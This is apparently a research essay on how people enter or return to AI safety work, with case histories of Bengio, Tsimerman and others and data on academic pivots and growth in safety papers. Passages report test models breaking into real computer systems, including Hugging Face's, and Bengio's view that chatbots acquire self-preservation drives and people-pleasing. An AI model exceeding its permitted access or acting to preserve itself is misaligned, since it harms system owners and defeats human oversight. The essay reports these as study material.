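The comparison applies only to people who could get a safety job now. Many can't, and for them the alternative to building career capital may be a year of rejected applications.

A more serious objection is that the years of preparation may do harm. An engineer who learns the trade at a leading AI company may help to make AI more powerful before anyone knows how to make it safe. If each of those years cancels out h years of safety work, the break-even becomes:

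p = (T + hd) / (T − d)

With h at one half and three years of building, the figure rises from 1.43 to 1.64 when T is 10, and from 2.5 to 3.25 when T is 5. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly to 80,000 Hours' advice on this subject. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he accepts that people can join a company to do safety work if they have checked that the work is genuine and won't in effect advance capabilities, but he doesn't extend this to taking a job at OpenAI or DeepMind for the career capital.

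One reply is that people can build much the same skills somewhere that doesn't develop advanced AI, such as a bank or an ordinary software company. That makes h close to zero, though they would learn less about how the newest models work. Another is that if one engineer turns down a job, the company will hire someone else. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers facing a version of this argument, who fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. The replacement argument is weakest for unusually good engineers, because their replacements would be worse at the job, and these engineers are the people the field most wants.

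Irpan also points out that safety work can advance capabilities. Researchers with safety in mind helped discover how AI systems improve with scale, and their work on learning from human feedback led to ChatGPT. At OpenAI, Ziegler worked on both human feedback and GPT-3, one of the company's most capable models at the time. Someone who starts safety work at once may therefore do some harm as well as good. Whether that is better than starting later depends on how much the good outweighs the harm, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Irpan thinks aiming for safety while confused is better than not aiming for it at all.

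The five careers don't settle the question, because we can't know how Irpan, Shai and Irving would have done if they had moved into AI safety at 25. They arrived with years of experience, but they hadn't gathered it in order to enter the field. Their histories do show that skills from robotics, neuroscience and film can turn out to be useful.

### Changes of employer within the field

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. He thinks the public and governments won't support limits on AI progress while they can't see what is happening inside AI companies, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He will still be working on AI safety, so this is a move within the field rather than a re-entry.

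Benton had already been gone for two weeks when another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned. Coxon's resignation prompted the essay Benton published that week, on 11 September, but not Benton's decision to leave.

Moves between safety jobs can inflate a count of entrants. Irving has held safety posts at OpenAI, DeepMind, AISI and Resolution, Ziegler at OpenAI, Redwood and METR, and Benton at Anthropic and METR. If each employer counted its recruits as new to the field, these three people would be counted as nine. The moves can still be useful without adding anyone to the field. Irving now works on kinds of research that he thinks the companies neglect, and Benton may be able to say things at METR that he couldn't say at Anthropic.

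### Why returns are hard to find

Clear public accounts of re-entry are scarce, and the closest cases tend not to meet the definition. One METR researcher left, worked on interpretability for part of the time away, and rejoined METR in August 2024, by then regarding the departure as a mistake. The researcher returned to a former employer but had not left the field. Irving thought he was giving up technical research and later went back to it full time, but AISI's work is AI safety by any ordinary definition, and he continued to do some alignment research while he was there.

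Re-entry may really be rare, because the field is so young. Suppose that 10% of the 400 people in McAleese's estimate for 2022 left that year, and that a fifth of them had returned by 2025. There would then be eight returners among 1,100 people. A random sample of 125, about the size of AE Studio's survey, would include about one returner on average, and nearly 40% of such samples would include none.

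The usual sources would miss many returners even if there were more of them. Surveys ask when people first heard of AI safety or how long they have worked in it, and someone with two years in the field, four at a bank and one more in the field can answer "three" or "seven" without mentioning the gap. Headcounts record only the total, so ten departures and ten returns look the same as no movement. Clay's review of fellowship alumni classified people by whether they still worked in AI safety, which groups those who left and came back with those who stayed.

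The field's unclear boundary also makes returns hard to identify. If a safety researcher spends two years improving a company's products and then rejoins its safety team, whether that counts as a return depends on how much of the product work was about safety. People also have less reason to write about coming back. Resignations from AI companies make news and people who change fields write long personal essays, while someone who resumes an old line of work may just update a profile.

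Dated job histories would help identify people who left AI safety work and later returned. Anyone with access to Clay's 647 LinkedIn profiles could look for a safety job, then at least a year of something else, then another safety job. The search would miss people who had removed the first job from their profile and those who wanted to return but couldn't get hired.

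## Case histories: established academics who redirected their research

Alex Irpan and Adam Shai changed only their own work when they moved into AI safety. A professor can also redirect a laboratory, its future students and some of its grant money, and governments may listen to her because of her reputation. But she has commitments that tie her to her old subject.

### What a professor can move

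Moving a research group's students to a new topic can take years. Suppose a professor supervises ten doctoral students on five-year degrees and takes on two new ones each year. If she starts every new student on safety and lets the others finish their current projects, four of the ten will be working on safety after two years, and all ten after five. She could ask the others to switch, but someone three years into a thesis would lose much of that work and have less to show an employer.

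Grant money can be just as hard to move, because funders usually award it for a stated project. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) review studies in which grant panels marked down novel proposals. They argue that funders adjust to new lines of research more slowly than journals and conferences do, so a professor may be able to publish safety research before she can get a public grant for it. Private donors fill some of the gap. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to nonprofits, universities and individuals working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

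When academics change fields, their reputation carries more weight with some people than with others. A famous prize may impress a minister whatever the winner now works on, but specialists in the new field will want new results, and old colleagues may think the move was a mistake.

### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, began his research career in 1986 and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He turned to AI safety in 2023, 37 years into his research career.

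Bengio had known the arguments about AI risk for more than a decade. One of his students, David Krueger, pressed them on him, and in 2019 he read a pre-publication копy of *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell on the danger of losing control of AI. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he followed Russell's reasoning but went on feeling good about his own work. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would enjoy large benefits long before then.

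He cared about the effects of AI. He had helped start the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, in 2017 and 2018, and later led an international working group on the subject. But he was thinking about harms such as discrimination and autonomous weapons, and was content to leave the study of losing control of AI to others.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, because it had largely mastered language and could at least appear to reason. GPT-4 was better still, apparently without any new principle. He had also been working for over two years on a training method that he hoped would add the deliberate reasoning these models lacked. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and began to read more about safety.

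He now blames his earlier attitude on motivated reasoning, which means believing what one needs to believe to carry on. In an April 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, he told Robert Wiblin that he had been trying to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about that, and that money had nothing to do with it. He thinks reason alone is usually too weak to overcome such a feeling, and that love for his children gave him a stronger one.

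Wiblin was wary of this kind of explanation, because sceptics can just as easily claim that people who worry about AI have read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that the arguments still have to be answered one by one. He had spent some time looking for someone who could reassure him but had found no one.

The shorter forecast can explain the timing, but love for his children can't, since he already had children in 2019. His motives may explain why he had relied so heavily on the longer forecast, but he is describing them in hindsight and nobody can check his account.

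His accounts also differ on how fast he changed. In the 2023 essay he says his concern "gradually grew" over the winter and spring. According to TIME's 2023 profile, *Yoshua Bengio*, he also took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Read alone, the open letter he published in October 2026 would suggest a sudden switch. In it he wrote of the arrival of ChatGPT, "At that moment, it felt like I had no choice." The essay is better evidence for dates because he wrote it within months of the events.

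Press reports can also mislead. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never said that. Wiblin reminded him that in 2019 he had apparently called worries about losing control "ridiculous". Bengio thought he had been referring to the scenario in the *Terminator* films, with its time travel and robots.

### From Mila to LawZero

Bengio took up a new scientific direction in 2023 but remained scientific director of Mila, the Montreal AI institute he had founded, until March 2025. He then gave up administrative work and moved to an advisory post because safety research was hard to combine with running the institute. Mila (2025) announced that he would keep his research chair and continue supervising dozens of master's and doctoral students.

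In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. It started with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that some of this will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. Bengio puts the commitment at more than $200 million, presumably in US dollars. That would support nearly 4,000 people for a year at Arb Research's figure of about $53,000 for a year's retraining grant. The governments weren't choosing between those two uses, but the comparison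 shows how much a famous scientist can raise.

LawZero's main project is what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Developers train today's chatbots to predict what a person would write next, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio thinks the first step teaches them human drives such as self-preservation, and the second teaches them to please. He wants instead to train a system to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would label most text as something somebody said, and the system would have to infer why they said it. Only text like mathematical proofs and measurements would be labeled as fact. If many people wrote that the Earth was flat, the system should conclude that they were mistaken.

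In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes how the Scientist AI could first be used as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. He has since extended the design to systems that act for themselves, and believes he can prove that they won't do harm of their own accord if their training meets certain conditions.

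Some commenters on the interview doubted the plan would help. One argued that a system that only answers questions would lose to one that acts, especially in war and business. Another thought Scientist AI would be more promising if governments first banned superintelligent AI. Others worry that it will arrive too late, since training a version as large as the leading models would cost billions. Bengio answers that no one has shown him a better path, and that the world should try several because the stakes are so high.

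Although Yoshua Bengio changed his mind about AI risk, Scientist AI continues much of his earlier research. It uses large neural networks and much of the same training data as existing models, and he was already trying to make networks reason. Professors who find a safety problem this close to their expertise have less to learn.

### The appeal of October 2026

A week after briefing the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents, Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He asks company researchers whether they want to take part in an effort that may be pushing humanity towards disaster, and urges those who put safety first to leave.

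He argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the companies' reasons for racing, which are that America must beat China and that each company trusts only itself to use the technology morally. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, on the fatalism that kept colleagues in their jobs.

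Bengio concedes that people inside have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He doesn't show that they would achieve more outside. LawZero would also benefit if they left, since he tells them it lacks "time, and people like you". He is asking for a bigger step than he took, because he kept his chair and students. Still, few people could have written to so many of the field's researchers as their former teacher.

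### Russell, Barak and Murfet

Stuart Russell turned to safety much earlier. He and Peter Norvig wrote the standard textbook on AI, and its first edition, in 1995, included a passage on what would happen if the field succeeded. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, at least 21 years after his interest began, and no single advance in AI explains that whole interval.

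Russell's case also shows how a professor can create a route into the field for others. Two of the eleven researchers interviewed for the Nonlinear project in 2022, Alex Turner and Stephen Casper, had been interns at CHAI. Unlike Russell, a student who joins such a centre follows a fairly ordinary academic path.

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, joined OpenAI in early 2024 to work on safety, the kind of move that Bengio now warns against. He entered the field without adopting its most pessimistic views. In late 2022 he and Ben Edelman had published an essay doubting that AI would take over the world by out-planning people. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he argued that the safety problem wouldn't solve itself, but also that humanity could survive a superintelligence that didn't share its aims. He has kept his ties to Harvard, where he taught a course on AI safety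 in 2025.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, left his post at the University of Melbourne for Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit. He specialised in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. It is the basis of singular learning theory, an account of how neural networks learn. Timaeus uses this theory to study how abilities develop inside a model during training. Like Shai with computational mechanics, Murfet applied mathematics he already knew to AI safety.

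Bengio and Russell built new organisations without leaving their universities, Barak split his time between a university and a company, and Murfet resigned. All four succeeded, so survivorship bias applies to these cases too.

### What it costs a scientist to change subject

Much larger datasets exist on scientists in general. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work and how the impact of their new papers changed. The main analysis covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015.

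For papers, the measure compares the journals a researcher cites in a new paper with those cited in their earlier ones:

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are lists of the share of citations that go to each journal. The pivot is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two lists have no journal in common. Suppose a researcher used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites A and C equally. Then a · b is 0.25 and |a| |b| is 0.5, so the pivot is 0.5.

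The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. They found it harder to publish, received fewer citations and were less likely to write a paper among the 5% most cited, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study. Hill and colleagues found this "pivot penalty" across fields, career stages and levels of funding, so seniority doesn't seem to protect a professor from it. The penalty has also grown over time.

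Researchers who change subject may differ from those who don't. Someone whose old subject has few promising questions left has more reason to leave, and might have written weaker papers anywhere. The COVID-19 pandemic provides a better test because it gave scientists everywhere a reason to move at the same time, whether or not their own work was going well. In a 2021 preprint, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science*, the same team found that scientists in all fields made large jumps to work on the virus. COVID papers generally had high impact because they were in high demand, but their impact fell steeply the further the researchers had moved from their earlier work. This still isn't a true experiment, because scientists chose whether to move and how far.

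In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the study praised the data but thought the team had explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The reviewer suggested that part of the penalty might come from changes in what journals prefer, or from the timing of rewards, for instance if work in a new area takes longer to gain recognition.

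*Become a better you* (2021) found what looks like the opposite. Scientists who changed direction more were more likely to see their citations per paper rise, and by a larger proportion. Both findings could be true, because this analysis compares scientists with their own past. Someone who moves and goes from 10 to 20 citations a paper has improved more than someone who stays put and averages 40 throughout, but still has half the impact. People who do badly in their first subject also have more room to improve.

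Bao, Lu and Li followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published at top machine-learning venues in the decade before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Those who stuck to their earlier topics published more papers, but their work had less impact after 2012. Previously successful scientists were slower to adapt. Most researchers made moderate changes, even though impact kept rising with larger ones, perhaps because a big change would have reduced their output too much.

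Of these studies, this one is the closest to AI safety, but the comparison is imperfect because the leading conferences were also turning to deep learning. Researchers who moved into the field were following their audience. A professor who moves into safety has the same advantage only if the people who judge her work value the subject.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that even PhD applicants face an admissions penalty for moving to a new discipline, and that those who enrol in one are less likely to graduate. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. If established academics benefit in the same way, a professor's first collaborator in AI safety could matter a great deal.

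Funders can try to pay scientists to change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used applications to the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much this costs. The agency sometimes sets aside money for a particular topic, and Myers looked at how far scientists would depart from their usual work to compete for it. He found that even a small change of direction took a substantial amount of money. But the scientists who pursued these targeted grants also seemed to be more productive, which may have more than offset the extra cost.

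Moving into AI safety may cost less than Myers's results suggest. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, animals and permits, while a machine-learning professor can study deception in language models with much the same tools as before. The machine-learning professor would also score low on Hill's measure, because she would keep citing many of the same papers. A professor of number theory or neuroscience would score much higher and would probably find the move harder.

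Citations are also a poor measure of how useful research is to the field. A method that helped one company catch a dangerous model could be more useful than a hundred well-cited papers. The pivot penalty is a better guide to how changing fields will affect a professor's standing, which helps explain why many don't change.

### What AI academics know and think

Before redirecting their research, an academic has to think the new subject is worth the sacrifice. In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presenting and discussing arguments about the risks of advanced AI. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted five or six months later replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

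None of the people who took a new action had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, so stated interest was a bad predictor, at least in this small group. The 51% is probably too high, because there was no comparison group and people were reporting to the person who had tried to persuade them.

Age made no clear difference in these interviews. Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index (a measure of how much a scientist publishes and how often others cite that work), which is a little surprising if successful people have the most to lose. However, Gates ran many comparisons and didn't correct for the number of them.

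The most practical finding was that researchers wanted to know which safety projects were close to their existing interests and skills. Gates concluded that concrete problems would attract them more than general philosophy would. This fits the pivot penalty well, since researchers can expect to do good work on projects close to what they already do. Gates's findings predate ChatGPT, however, and researchers may now give quite different answers.

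For a later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mainly those who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. About 10% responded (111 people, most of them academics). The survey found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about. If the same people answered the first two questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. They presumably want someone to monitor the risk but don't think it is very large.

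Many respondents didn't know the field's basic vocabulary. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an intelligent system will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, because they help with almost any final goal. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but the detailed results are less stark, since 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

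People who knew the term were a little less likely to think the risks were overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Scepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, because people who find an idea far-fetched have little reason to read about it.

Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings at random, including a piece by Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophic risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. The sample was small and the texts were short. Still, Bengio read a whole book by Russell without redirecting his research, so there is little reason to expect much from an excerpt.

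### Is the field closed to academics?

Academics may also have stayed away because of the people in AI safety. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

Some of the complaints are about how the field does research. Many safety researchers publish on LessWrong instead of at conferences, and specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. In 2023 Krueger reported that safety researchers had told him they avoided the usual venues because they were too busy, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

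Other complaints concern money and personal relationships. Much of the funding comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, and many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date or used to work with one another. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, admitted that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet".

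Defenders of the field's publishing habits point to speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research noted that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when new models appear so often. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with some overworked reviewers using chatbots to do their reviews. These are good reasons to publish online first, but they don't explain why someone would never submit the paper to a conference afterwards.

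The other reply is that the reputation is out of date. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says academia is "not hurting for students". Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. A professor who takes up safety now can expect plenty of applicants for her lab, which wasn't true when Russell founded CHAI.

Student demand for supervisors in AI safety shows that the subject has become respectable, but the field could still be insular. Whether established academics are welcome depends on who gets grants, collaborators and jobs, and a professor from another discipline may still be unknown to everyone who offers them. She has one advantage over Altair's random person, a long public record that anyone can read.

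## Dated evidence on sudden switches after advances in AI

Yoshua Bengio and Adam Shai both connect their moves into AI safety with ChatGPT. Its release date is public, so anyone can check what they wrote and did before it. Papers and interviews from before such an event can show whether someone was already worried, and dated applications could show whether many people moved just after it.

### Three kinds of trigger

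An unexpected advance in AI capabilities mainly changes people's beliefs about timing. An incident in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm is evidence about whether people can control such systems. When an insider issues a public warning, outsiders learn what someone with better access believes, and they have to decide whether to trust it.

Each trigger should influence different people. Someone who thought dangerous AI was fifty years away has reason to reconsider after a capability shock. Someone who already expected it soon, but trusted the companies' precautions, learns more from an incident. A warning should matter most to people who can't judge the systems for themselves.

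The triggers are hard to separate. A model that breaks into a company's computers both demonstrates a capability and causes an incident. In 2026, a striking mathematical result in May was followed by two incidents in the summer and a widely read resignation in September. Someone who applied for a safety fellowship that autumn could have been responding to any or none of these events.

### Jacob Tsimerman and the unit distance problem

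On 23 July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. At the winners' press conference in Philadelphia he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He was 38 and had finished his doctorate fifteen years earlier, so his move falls on the border between mid-career and late-career entry.

The next day, the Chinese technology site Huxiu said in *刚拿完菲尔兹奖，他扭头加盟OpenAI* (2026) that a direct trigger was an OpenAI model solving the Erdős unit distance problem in May. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. About 80 years ago, Paul Erdős found a good arrangement based on a square grid and conjectured that no other could do much better. The model found a much better one by replacing the whole numbers behind the grid with a series of increasingly complex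 number systems.

Nine mathematicians, including Tsimerman, responded to the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation". He had thought about the problem a little, but had believed the conjecture was probably true and never considered trying to disprove it. Daniel Litt called the disproof the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Even experts were surprised, so the AI's capability could well have shocked Tsimerman too. Huxiu reports that Tsimerman had once tried the same approach and given up because it took too long.

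But Huxiu doesn't quote Tsimerman saying that the result made him move. In the remarks that reporters quoted, he talks about a trend. In an interview the day after the press conference, reported in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". He said people had claimed that a machine that could speak would never do maths, and then that one that could do contest problems would never do research.

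Tsimerman's concern about extinction also predates the result. In 2025 he and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch wrote a paper classifying "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills all or nearly all of humanity (Nichols, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*). In an interview with the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, quoted by the Chinese news site ifeng in *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), he said there was a good chance that AI would cause human extinction, and that he would support a pause in its development but didn't expect one. The interview came out in 2026, so the paper is firmer evidence that he was worried before May.

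The unit distance result therefore didn't create his concern, though it may have affected when he moved. At the press conference he said he had already begun turning towards AI safety. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, reports that he had also stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he couldn't be sure that mathematics had a future. Huxiu says he had stopped taking doctoral students altogether. The result might have prompted the move if he first discussed a job with OpenAI in June, but not if he did so before May.

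The medal could explain why Tsimerman made his announcement in July, even without the model's result in May. According to ifeng, another winner, Yu Deng, learned of his award in January. If Tsimerman heard at about the same time, he knew months before the model's result that he would soon have the highest honour in his subject and a large audience. He told Understanding AI that he was trying to direct people into AI safety "because I have some publicity on me now".

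Other mathematicians saw the same advances and reacted differently. Understanding AI's reporter spoke to more than 20 of them in Philadelphia and found many optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Deng expected AI to handle technical details while people came up with the theories. Ken Ono, a 57-year-old number theorist, gave up a tenured chair in December 2025 after AI's progress impressed him, but Huxiu reports that he joined a start-up building AI for mathematics. Such advances can evidently lead people to build more capable AI as well as to work on its safety. Tsimerman probably chose safety work because he already believed that AI could kill everyone.

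Nichols describes the move as leaving the university, but Cohen specifies that Tsimerman is taking leave and intends to apply mathematical methods to AI. Taking leave makes a sudden switch less risky, because he can presumably go back.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, responded to the advances of the early 2020s by leaving Google in 2023, at 75, and warning the public. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes him telling *Rolling Stone* that year that digital intelligence might replace humans as "the apex intelligence", which he considered a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He did not take a safety job, so a headcount of safety staff would leave him out, but because he is so eminent, his warnings may have prompted other people to move into the field.

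### The growth in safety papers

Tsimerman and Hinton are famous, and famous people may respond to events in unusual ways. Counts of published papers cover far more researchers, though in much less detail.

Silva mainly set out to test whether AI safety research neglects harm to Black people, but the work also produced a useful count of safety papers. The study covers 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model screened each title and abstract for papers that might be about safety or ethics. A related model then kept those in which safety or ethics was at least as important as the paper's other goals.

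| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Growth in the conferences explains little of this increase. If safety had kept its 2020 share of papers, there would have been about 100 safety papers in 2025. The number of safety papers grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, rising 3.6-fold, compared with 2.2-fold the following year. The absolute increase was larger from 2024 to 2025, at 702 papers compared with 420 the year before.

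Classification errors probably don't explain the rise either. A second language model agreed with the first on 98% of decisions about which papers to keep for closer reading. It agreed on only 85% of decisions about whether the concern was important enough, and much of that agreement could be due to chance because most papers passed the test. Such errors could easily make the count too high or too low, but they would have to grow enormously from year to year to produce a 38-fold increase. A change in vocabulary is a bigger worry, because if researchers who once wrote about "robustness" began to call the same work "safety", the count would rise without anyone changing subject.

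The timing fits a response to ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. Research takes months to complete and get through review, so many papers accepted in 2024 probably began in 2023. But Hinton's warning, new government interest in AI safety and more funding also came in 2023, and a yearly count can't separate the effects of events only months apart.

The paper count is also a poor measure of how many people entered the field. A professor and eight students can produce ten papers even if none of them is new to the field, and someone who has just joined a company may publish nothing.

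### Computer scientists who moved into AI

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, tracked individual researchers, but they studied moves into AI as a whole rather than into AI safety. They sorted 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 into AI, systems (including networks and security) and theory. They then labelled each of 3.7 million authors, year by year, by the field of most of their papers that year. They counted a move when an author's label changed from one active year to the next.

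Of the 918,862 moves found, 53.81% were into AI. This effect is smaller than it may appear, because with only two fields and no overall drift, half of all moves would go each way. The figures imply that at least 70,000 more moves went into AI than out of it over 36 years. They count moves rather than people, so someone whose labels ran systems, AI, systems, AI would count three times.

Lu and colleagues also estimated that moderately successful researchers were the most likely to move into AI, with the likelihood peaking at the 82nd percentile for publications. When they measured success by citations, the peak implied by their coefficients was beyond the top of the scale, so the likelihood kept rising with success.

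The result for age is confusing. The paper describes the people who moved as mid-career and puts the peak at "age 31.8", but defines age as years since a person's first paper. Someone who first published at 25 would then reach the peak at about 57, which is late-career. If the definition is right, the paper's conclusion that late-career researchers don't retrain is wrong.

Their estimate also controls for how long people have worked in their current subfield. Each extra active year there lowers the odds of moving into AI by about 18%, so someone who has worked only on computer networks for thirty years is unlikely to move, regardless of the age at which moves peak. Each year without a publication raises the odds by about 6%, perhaps because people returning to research after a break are readier to change subject, or because they retrained during the break.

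Much of the study concerns breakthroughs, especially the AlexNet image-recognition network in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and later large language models. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to more than 55% between 2017 and 2025. But the analysis of who moved gives every year its own baseline, so it can't measure anything that affected all researchers equally in a given year, as ChatGPT might have in 2023. AI also gained more people than it lost in every year, including years without a breakthrough.

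The study would miss the safety moves that matter most here. Bengio worked on AI before and after 2023, so his label wouldn't have changed. Tsimerman's number theory papers mostly fall outside computer science. A systems researcher who moved into AI after 2017 may have wanted to build better models without ever thinking about safety.

Neither Silva nor Lu and colleagues can identify anyone's motives, because researchers could write the same paper in the same year out of fear, out of ambition or in response to a funder's new priorities.

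### Useful methods, money and jobs

David Krueger, the Montreal professor who had pressed the arguments about AI risk on Bengio, thinks alignment research grew because it had become useful and commercially valuable. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, had many of the abilities of later chatbots, but it took skill to draw them out, and alignment methods made such models do what users wanted. Krueger says most of the newcomers weren't seriously concerned about extinction. He remembers a period when students wanted to work on alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time.

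The subjects of Silva's 2,182 safety papers partly support him. Of these papers, 398 are about training models to behave as intended and 422 are about attacking them to find weaknesses. Only 28 are about keeping control of AI systems, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. The abstracts of 37% of the papers don't describe any harm. If fear of catastrophe had brought most of these researchers into the field, more of them would probably mention it.

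Some of the evidence doesn't fit so well. Interpretability is the largest subject, with 761 papers, and its commercial value is less obvious. The figure of 28 is also too low a measure of the field's interest in catastrophe, because many safety researchers never submit to conferences.

Krueger also says that in 2021, and more often in 2022, AI professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had began telling him they were seriously worried about human extinction. Most of this happened before ChatGPT came out, so their concern may have built up over several models. But he was known for such views, so worried colleagues had more reason to approach him than unworried ones did.

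Money is another rival explanation. Huxiu puts the salary of a tenured professor at $150,000 to $350,000 a year, and total pay for a senior scientist at a leading AI company at $500,000 to $1.5 million. It considers money a secondary reason for someone of Tsimerman's standing. Higher pay could explain why an academic joins an AI company, but not why they choose the safety team over other well-paid teams.

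The number of jobs also nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, by Stephen McAleese's estimates, so more people could have entered the field even if nobody's beliefs had changed. But companies and donors probably created many of those jobs in response to the same advances that alarmed individual researchers. Adjusting for the number of jobs would therefore also remove part of the effect of those advances.

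The speed of a change can help show whether worry about AI or new jobs caused it. A company needs months to approve a budget and advertise posts, while a worried engineer can apply for a course the same evening. New jobs are therefore unlikely to explain a jump in applications within two weeks of an event, but they could plausibly explain an increase in papers over a year.

### The incidents and the warning of 2026

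In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that models being tested had broken into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He warned that systems able to "hack anything" would soon exist. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

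Coxon's warning had some marks of credibility that other alarming posts lack. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave up his equity to leave, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. US Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

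None of this shows that anyone changed careers. Coxon was leaving a job, so his resignation is evidence about entry into the field only if it led other people to join. Dates can rule out some supposed responses, such as Joe Benton's departure from Anthropic, which came before Coxon's resignation.

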